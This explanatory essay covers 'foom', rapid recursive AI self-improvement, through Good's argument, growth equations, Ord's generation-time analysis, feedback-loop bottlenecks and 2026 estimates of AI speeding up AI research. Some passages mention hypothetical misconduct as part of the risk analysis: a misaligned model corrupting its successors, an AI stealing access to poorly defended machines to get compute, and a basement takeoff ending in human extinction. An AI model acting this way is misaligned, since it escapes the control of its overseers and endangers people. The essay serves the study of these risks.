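# Rapid AI self-improvement ("foom"), with and without humans alongside

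## What "foom" means

"Foom" is an informal word for a possible event in which an AI system, or a series of systems that each help build the next, improves itself so rapidly that it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone else can respond. The word imitates the sound of something bursting into flame. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the mid-twentieth century, but for most of that time they had no data. They have some now because AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models.

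A foom would end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking. People could hardly correct such a system if it had the wrong goals, so discussions of foom quickly turn to alignment. Alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals that its makers, or people who had reflected on the matter, would want it to have. An AI with other goals is called misaligned.

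### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the reasoning its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes five steps.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
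4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is then "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, points out that Good left the words "in their turn" for the reader to fill in. The argument can fail at this repetition. Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, but step 4 requires the second machine to be a better designer by enough to make up for the third machine being harder to design. If every machine gained half as much over its predecessor as that predecessor had gained, the chain could run forever and the total gain would never exceed twice the first one. According to Cunningham's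 *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a catalogue of who coined which term in this field, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. It states that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's paper contains no argument for this thesis, and whether it holds is mostly an empirical matter.

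Good also didn't say how long each step would take. His argument would be just as sound if each one took thirty years, so it supports an explosion at most, because a foom must also be fast.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) documents earlier ideas close to Good's. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on machines that build other machines. He described a critical size below which the products get simpler with each generation and above which the process can become explosive. Good himself wrote of an "explosion" in 1959, and he was already concerned about whose goals the machines would have. He wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

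Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Both dates have passed without such a machine. That counts against the two men's timing more than against the argument, which doesn't depend on a date. Vinge also thought a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, a point that has held up better. It makes Good's proviso that the machine be docile look like a very large assumption to make in passing.

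### Where the words came from

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist whose California institute was among the first to work on the dangers of superintelligence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design a benevolent AI would need and included a section on "seed AI", a starting program able to understand and modify itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits the phrase to Yudkowsky's work of that year, while Cunningham takes it from Yudkowsky's 2007 book chapter. From the start, the phrase was associated with a single program reading and rewriting its own source code.

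The earliest known use of "foom" is in a blog post of 19 November 2008 by the economist Robin Hanson, who was trying to summarise Yudkowsky's position in order to disagree with it. Yudkowsky adopted the word. The two men spent late 2008 debating how sudden and how local an AI takeoff would be, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* indexes the exchange. In his post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or go foom when turned on itself, and that steady progress at something like a human pace is extremely unlikely. Since then, AI has contributed more and more to AI research without doing either, which seems to count slightly against his claim. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself, because people still do some of the slow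 parts.

The rest of the vocabulary is inconsistent. Cunningham went through 28 publications, from Good's paper to essays of June 2026, and found that most of the terms in them appear only once. Even the shared terms change meaning from one author to the next. In 2008 Hanson used "singularity" to mean a world economy that doubles every week to every month. In 2021 William Nordhaus, another economist, used it to mean any growth above 20% a year, which is a doubling in just under four years. That doubling time is up to two hundred times as long as Hanson's. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Hanson put the doubling time of the economy of his time at about fifteen years, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense means growth nearly four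 times faster than that, followed by further acceleration.

### Four things that people run together

RSI is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building AI, whether or not humans still take part. The second half of that definition does most of the work. A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, makes it exact. They call the mechanism that proposes, tests and adopts changes the improver, *I*, and whatever it changes the target, *X*. One round of improvement at version *k* is then

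X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where Φ is the feedback that guides the change. A system can go round this many times, with *X* better after every round, while *I* stays as it was. RSI begins when the improver is itself among the things that improve. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew the line in the same place a decade earlier: for Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the software has to get better at getting better.

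Full automation of AI research, by contrast, means that no human does any of the work. Some writers, including Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, call this "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has since called that the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' own productivity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term more broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all the work to humans doing none. A good reason to prefer the broad usage when comparing processes with and without people is that the narrow one excludes people by definition, so nobody can ask what difference their presence makes.

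A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" or "slow" refers only to how long that takes. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which progress keeps speeding up, so that each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Some economists use a stricter definition. In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish growth whose rate rises without limit but stays finite at every moment from growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Only the second is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

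These four don't always occur together in practice. A fast takeoff could happen without RSI if human researchers stumbled on a much better way to build AI, and the first systems of that kind might then go from useless to superhuman in months with no help from AI. AISafety.info, a site of introductions to the field, reports that Yudkowsky himself now thinks ordinary improvement by humans may produce large leaps before any self-improvement matters. The same site treats "foom" as a near-synonym for a fast, sudden takeoff, whatever drives it. The narrower sense, in which self-improvement drives the takeoff, is closer to the 2008 debate and gives the word a meaning distinct from "fast takeoff".

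An intelligence explosion can also happen without a fast takeoff. Christiano thinks an explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. If doubling times shrank from four years to two and then to one, growth would be accelerating, but people would have most of a decade to notice.

Full automation can happen without RSI if the automated research doesn't improve the AI that does it. Suppose an AI system does all the research on speech recognition, and each new model transcribes better than the last, but the new models never take over the research. RSI can also happen while people still do some of the work. An explosion could then start, but it would meet a ceiling, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole (Amdahl's law in computer engineering). If human decisions take 5% of the time in a research cycle and cannot go faster, making everything else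 instantaneous speeds up the cycle only twentyfold. The explosion continues past that point only if the human share shrinks.

### Some hard cases

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky offered a useful test for whether a feedback loop is real. A friend who earns $100,000 a year, and spends all of it, agrees to try investing and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His cumulative earnings now grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, which is still linear growth, but he thinks he has discovered compound interest because he used past earnings to raise his earning rate. Yudkowsky suggested giving the friend another $10,000 and watching what happens to his income. If he habitually reinvests half of any money he gets, his income will rise and each increase will lead to more, but if he buys a fixed $100 of bonds each year regardless, the extra money will make no lasting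 difference.

A compiler that compiles itself fails the test. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the result run faster. Compiling its own source code produces a faster compiler that performs exactly the same translations, so compiling the source again changes nothing. Yudkowsky allowed for a version that searches for speed-ups until its time runs out, so that a faster copy would find a few more. That version does improve itself repeatedly, but if the first pass makes it 20% faster and each further gain is a fifth of the one before, the total speed-up rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never gets above 25%.

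A stronger example is a real program, Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion of a space-battle game called Traveller without ever having played a human. It was recursive by the standard of Liu and colleagues, because the rules that made the improvements were among the things that changed. Its progress still stalled, even with Lenat stepping in to prune its rules, so recursion does not guarantee much improvement.

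Engineers who write code with AI are harder to classify. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered chip engineers, who already used computers to design chips. He guessed that chips, which then doubled in power every eighteen months, would take nineteen months if the engineers had computers ten years older and seventeen if they had computers ten years newer. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that the company would just buy more of the old machines. He contrasted this with an imaginary case in which the engineers themselves run as software on the chips they make. If those engineers ran on chips six doublings ahead, they would do everything 64 times faster, including designing the next chip. Today's AI-assisted engineers fall somewhere between these cases. Part of the thinking now happens on the chips, so the loop exists and the case counts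 as RSI in the wide sense. The strength of the loop depends on what was slowing the engineers down. Better models help a great deal if the engineers were mostly waiting for code, but much less if they were mostly waiting for experiments to finish or for colleagues to approve their changes.

A laboratory where AI does all the research but progress slows down has full automation and no explosion. Whether it has RSI depends on why it slowed. One possible reason is that problems are getting harder faster than the AI researchers are getting better. In that case each generation is still a better researcher than the last, so the loop exists even though progress slows. The other is that the laboratory removed its human staff too early. In a 2026 essay that Cunningham includes, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines "adequacy" as the first point at which AI can barely keep a field going without people.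 At "parity", removing the AI would hurt more than removing the humans, and at "supremacy", removing the humans would raise output. A laboratory that removed its staff at adequacy would become fully automated, but its output would drop.

The last case is a steady tenfold speed-up that never accelerates. Capability that used to double every six months now doubles every eighteen days. This is not an intelligence explosion, because the doubling time fell once and then stayed constant. It could still be an alarmingly fast takeoff, since progress that would have taken ten years takes one. The growth curve alone can't show whether this is RSI. The AI may have given a single boost, like the friend's bond, that later models add nothing to. Or each model may be a better researcher than the last, with rising difficulty exactly cancelling the gain. Yudkowsky's windfall would distinguish the two. If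 the laboratory were given a model from several generations ahead, its pace would jump in the second case but not in the first.

Whether that last laboratory has gone foom depends on how quickly anyone else could respond. A year might be enough for a rival with similar models, but probably not for a legislature.

### From a basement to a company

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) summarizes the scenario that people arguing about foom in 2008 mostly had in mind. A small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement", a system that needs very little computing power. By recursive self-improvement, it goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, in a world much like today's that has made no preparations. Barring some technical breakthrough, the system doesn't care whether humans live, and soon everyone is dead.

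Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks much of this is still right. He expects that someone will discover a fairly simple core of intelligence far more powerful than today's methods, that training it will take frighteningly little computing power, and that getting from a version that looks irrelevant to a superintelligent one will take very little research. He offers the human cortex as proof that such a core can exist. The cortex is decent evidence that a compact and powerful general learner is possible, but much weaker evidence that the first artificial one will surpass humans within weeks of seeming useless. So far, the systems that have advanced are instead large models that need data centres.

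Favaro and Clark describe self-improvement taking place inside a company, Anthropic. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Staff give Claude a goal and often let it find the method, but they still make most of the decisions about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon a line of work. People and models run experiments together to produce a newly trained model, which then helps develop the next one. "Self-improvement" here refers to improvement across a series of models, rather than a single program rewriting its own source code.

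Favaro and Clark write that full RSI has not arrived and is not inevitable. They describe three possible futures. The trend might stall, which they think is unlikely. It might continue, with AI doing most of the work while people set directions and judge results, which is where they believe things are heading. Or AI could come to build its own successors, with people moving to oversight and verification. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and a company that sells AI has reasons to expect progress to continue. But Favaro and Clark also report problems, including that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code.

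The two scenes differ most in how many chances people get to intervene. In the basement, human influence ends when somebody starts the program, and the goals it has by then will probably be the ones that matter. In the company, people can inspect each new model before it helps to build another, and can refuse to go on. But Favaro and Clark warn that the rare misalignment of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one. People might therefore still be working at the company several generations after they lost their influence over the models.

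One extreme is what some people loosely call a "random foom", one whose final goals nobody chose and over which humans have no influence. The other is a foom with humans alongside, in which people supply the goals, approve the steps, share the work, enhance their own minds or keep a share of the result. Both phrases are informal, and neither they nor "foom" itself are among the terms that Cunningham collected. "Random" is especially loose, since a system's goals would come from somewhere even if nobody picked them. The underlying question is whether human involvement matters, and in particular whether a foom that nobody steered would leave the universe worse off than one with humans alongside.

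## What decides whether self-improvement runs away

Good's argument fails if each machine improves too little on the one before. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is an early statement of the question of how much improvement is needed. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or to get more and faster computers, which make further thinking possible. Yudkowsky asked how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much extra thinking the AI gains for the thinking it puts in.

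Yudkowsky's illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom emits neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to less than one. Fermi's reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down twenty-eight minutes later. Without claiming that minds behave like uranium, Yudkowsky pointed out that Fermi could pull out the control rod a few inches at a time because he understood neutrons, whereas nobody understands nearly as well how hard it is to improve a general AI.

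In what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", the returns on self-improvement are too low to sustain it. For many problems in computing, exponentially more computing power gives only a linear gain. If self-improvement works the same way, an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself would gain log(*w*), and reinvesting the gain would give log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process stalls almost immediately. In an "intelligence combustion", a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown about exponentially for decades, and growth speeds up gradually. The case for an explosion is that people have gained a great deal from farming, science and computers without ever being able to use those gains to give themselves bigger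 brains or faster neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent. That is a good reason to think AI has a source of growth that people lacked, but it doesn't show how much growth that source would produce.

### The growth equation

Most later work puts the question into one equation. Let *A* stand for an AI's capability and *t* for time. Then

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the rate at which capability improves. The constant *k* sets the pace, and the returns exponent *r* determines how strongly the rate depends on current capability. Doubling *A* multiplies the rate by 2^r.

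If *r* is exactly 1, improvement stays in proportion to capability, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, capability still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Capability then approaches infinity at a definite date, called a singularity.

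If *A* = 1 at the start and *k* = 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1 and 1/(1 − t) for r = 2.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.103 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

At t = 1, the r = 2 curve reaches infinity, while the other two are at 2.25 and 2.72. At t = 0.1, though, all three are within 1% of each other.

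In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. He takes the date of the singularity to mean that something missing from the equation must take over before then. A curve with r above 1 could still fit a wide range of capabilities before it failed, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of bacteria well even though no dish holds infinitely many.

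An *r* above 1 is also not enough for a foom. With *r* = 1.1, capability has to grow about a thousandfold before its percentage growth rate doubles. That could take a month or a century, depending on *k*.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to give *r* some content borrows from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how a stock of ideas *A* grows when *L* researchers work on it:

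dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ sets how much progress increases with the number of researchers. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. Jones put λ at 1 or less because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time on coordination. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones. *A* appears only to the power 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls if the number of researchers is fixed. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers grew too.

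AI changes this equation by changing what *L* is. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let *A* measure how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed stock of compute *C* then runs a number of AI researchers proportional to *C* times *A*. Putting *L* = C·A into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form of the growth equation, with k = δ·C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Better software now enlarges the workforce that produces better software. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers arrive faster than the problems get harder.

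Similar values of λ and β can lead to opposite outcomes, as an example with invented numbers shows. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which then does 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as much research. The next percentage gain is 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard to find. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15%, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in just under eight years. If β is 0.9 instead, the next gain is 1.87 times as hard to find, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If the first doubling again takes a year, the tenth takes three and a half.

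*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines *r* differently from Ord, as λ divided by β. In the first invented case, this *r* is 1.4 and Ord's is 1.2. Under both definitions, *r* exceeds the threshold of 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but values above or below the threshold can't be compared directly.

A more serious difficulty is that *A* in this derivation measures efficiency. Ord notes that the equation really describes a "labour explosion", in which copies of a researcher multiply but never get cleverer. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the derivation to cleverer systems by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could easily be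 too cautious, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one genius can. The derivation errs in the other direction by holding compute fixed but not letting a shortage of it slow the research.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In the growth equation, each gain in capability immediately contributes to the next. Real AI research happens in rounds. A laboratory develops an improvement, trains a system with it and tests the system, and only then can the system help with further research. Ord's main contribution, published in August 2026, is to work out what difference the rounds make.

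Treating separate steps as a smooth curve often makes no difference. If someone holds a microphone thirty metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. When the steps last months, the smooth curve misleads. Suppose r = 2 again, and each round adds A² to capability, starting from 1. Successive rounds give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This growth is extremely fast, but each round adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite after any finite number of rounds. The smooth curve with the same exponent reaches infinity at t = 1.

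A singularity is still possible if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time, by analogy with population growth and epidemics. His theorem is that capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
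- The gains, added up over all the rounds, pass every limit.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly faster, the total time is finite (about a hundred years), and gains as small as 1/*n* per round are enough to produce a singularity by the end of that time.

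These two cases also show that a process that never reaches infinity can be more dangerous than one that does. Suppose each round in the case without a singularity multiplies capability, A, by 2^A, an example Ord uses. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it is a number with 620 digits. In the case with a singularity, the first million rounds take more than thirteen years and add about 14 to capability in total.

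In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in which each generation of machines takes less time to develop than the last. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research behind each doubling. After one doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total can be finite even if the speed-up isn't exponential. It is finite if the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, but infinite if that generation is only *n* times as fast.

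The example depends on every part of the process speeding up along with the researchers. By the tenth doubling, somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about a day and a half. As Ord says, each doubling of chip performance has also taken more labour and capital than the last, but in Solomonoff's sum the work per doubling is constant.

If the generation time has any minimum, however short, a singularity cannot happen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for smooth growth. It takes Jones's equation with AI labour and adds a fixed delay before an improvement reaches the workforce. Capability then stays finite at every date, whatever the exponents, though it still grows much faster than exponentially if λ exceeds β. With a three-month delay and one illustrative set of exponents, the logarithm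 of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold 6.4 months later and a hundred-millionfold 6.4 months after that. The proof covers only systems in which all the AI labour arrives late, so it would not apply if a second channel fed improvements back at once.

Fermi's reactor shows how much the generation time matters, even when growth is only exponential. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the slow decay of fission products, and without them its multiplication factor would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. Because the reaction depended on these delayed neutrons, its output took two minutes to double. According to Yudkowsky, a pile with the same multiplication factor, 1.0006, from prompt neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster.

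Doubling time is easier to measure than generation time, but it is a poor substitute because it also depends on how much each round improves capability. A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the gain per round keeps growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Liu and colleagues make the related point that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

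Ord lists self-improvement loops whose rounds take decades (inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines), months (finding a better way to train the next model) and seconds (an AI rewriting the software that feeds it instructions and tools). The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slow ones keep making progress. Training is probably the most important slow step. Chan and colleagues say current training runs can take three months or more. A laboratory could instead keep improving one model after its main training, or train to a given level with less computation, but they are unsure how much either would help. Testing also takes time, as does human review where a laboratory requires it.

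### From speed-up to plateau

If the generation time has a floor, the end of the story changes. Ord considers the following course plausible.

0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more and more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs throughout, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
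3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Phase 1 is the intelligence explosion, and it is temporary. In an invented example, each round improves capability by 50%, and a round takes a year when people do the research but a month once the generation time reaches its floor. Capability then grows by 50% a year in phase 0 and about 130-fold a year in phase 2. All of the acceleration comes from completing twelve rounds a year instead of one, so a forecaster who accepts Ord's picture should worry less about the exact value of *r* and more about how far the generation time can fall. Ord has suggested requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

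This picture depends on his assumption that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve, the gain per round shrinks and growth in phase 2 becomes slower than exponential. If the gain per round grows instead, phase 2 would keep accelerating even at the floor, as in the sequence that went from 1,806 to three million.

Ord lists several possible ceilings for phase 3: the limit of what intelligence can do, the energy and matter within reach, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, and gaps in the training data. Growth might even stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. So two intelligence explosions with different starting points could plateau at different levels of intelligence, and the resulting AI may not be close to perfectly rational.

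### Several loops and their shortages

AI feeds back into AI research by several routes, which a single exponent combines into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates these routes and measures the strength of each as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in capability yields 0.7% more research progress, that link has strength 0.7.

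Their baseline model has two loops. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, which is a loop with a single link. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, which is a loop with two links. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, and progress accelerates without any growth in human staff or compute if the loops together exceed 1:

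(algorithms → research) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → research) > 1

If the sum of the loop strengths is below 1, progress fizzles out, and if it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. This sum equals the returns exponent. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the one-link loop has strength 1 − β and the two-link loop has strength λ, which add up to 1 + λ − β. In the earlier invented example, where λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.2.

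A shortage could stop an explosion by weakening one of the links that add up to the exponent. Suppose laboratories run short of something that AI can't replace, and the link from capability to research weakens from 0.7 to 0.4. The sum drops to 0.9 and the acceleration ends, although the AI systems are no worse than before. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the strengths of the links are unlikely to stay constant, and by their rough calibration the sum has not yet passed 1.

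Human labour is one possible bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, any part of research that AI can't take over, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing, limits how much the whole can speed up. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough produces an explosion, even though some tasks resist automation. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

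Compute for experiments might be harder to get around. A new training method may look good in a small test and fail at full size. If a convincing experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they make compute go further in the experiments and the final training run equally. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and an AI could work on improving extrapolation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

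Data limits how far improved algorithms can raise an AI's capability. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, so it needs fewer human examples. AI research is partly like this, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biology is much less like this, because many of its answers come from slow and expensive experiments. An AI could therefore improve at an increasing rate in the skills AI research requires, but not in most others. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It wouldn't amount to superintelligence unless it eventually spread to other skills.

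They also expect "growth spurts", in which the sum exceeds 1 for a while and then falls back. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on the cheaper process saves almost nothing. Other improvements have a low limit. Code that already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a chip can only become twice as fast. During a spurt, an outside observer would see real acceleration and might well mistake it for the start of a foom.

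Yudkowsky argued against treating such limits as fixed because an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles, whereas a pile of uranium doesn't push the control rod back out. An AI short of compute might earn money to buy more, or steal access to poorly defended machines. Cunningham and colleagues include a lawful version among their loops, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for chips and data, which make AI more capable. Adding these economic loops makes acceleration possible even if the research loops aren't enough on their own. But the economic loops are unlikely to produce a foom, since factories and power stations take years to build.

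### What a measurement can settle

Ord warns that measuring *r* for a few months can't show whether growth will run away without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how capability and its rate of improvement are related throughout the future, and slow progress can give way to faster progress, or the reverse. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the simple equation, rising growth rates mean that *r* exceeds 1 and capability becomes infinite by a finite date. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against.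 He would also consider how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. The average time between a system's errors on one kind of task becomes infinite once it stops making them, even if it is still hopeless at everything else.

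Li and colleagues worked out how much warning an ideal observer would get. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial pace, and only has to decide between steady progress and one specific pattern of acceleration, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The warning is shorter when progress comes in larger steps. Under illustrative settings where the explosion takes around a year and a half on average, if each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer can decide after 130 improvements, about 6.6 months in, with ten months left. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine, which takes about seventeen months on average and leaves less than two months. Real observers see much less, although they can look at things the model leaves out, such as the share of research done by AI.

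Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that he thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably". He also warned that self-improvement wouldn't be safe even without an explosion. He thinks the steady tenfold speed-up, one of the hard cases described earlier, would still bring many of the dangers even though it crosses no threshold. At that pace, a law that took two years to draft and pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at the old speed. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the development of capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond.

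## How fast AI is improving AI now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their model of feedback loops and found the loops too weak to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or more chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into one scale. They estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive, and that the actual gain has been about 9%.

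### The September calibration

The 15% comes from two estimates. The first is how much algorithms improve with more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of training algorithms triples every year. The staff and experimental compute of leading laboratories have also roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. The second estimate is how much capability rises with efficiency. Across past models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) went with a rise of 6.5 points on the index, and the calculation treats a gain in efficiency as equivalent to the same gain in compute. One per cent more effort therefore adds about 0.065 of a point. The loop sustains itself only if that 0.065 of a point raises effort by another 1%, or about 15% (1/6.5) for each full point.

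The 9% figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic surveyed its engineers about a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported working about four times as fast. Sixteen successive gains of 9%, one for each point, multiply to about four, whereas sixteen gains of 15% would multiply to more than nine.

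The survey is the weakest part of this. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks what question the staff were answering and how long they spent on it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4.4% per point. Even a true fourfold gain in engineering would speed up research by less than fourfold, because laboratories also need compute for experiments.

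The threshold could just as easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times a year. If ten is right and research inputs still triple, the return on research effort roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. So the gap between the threshold and the 9% is smaller than the uncertainty in either.

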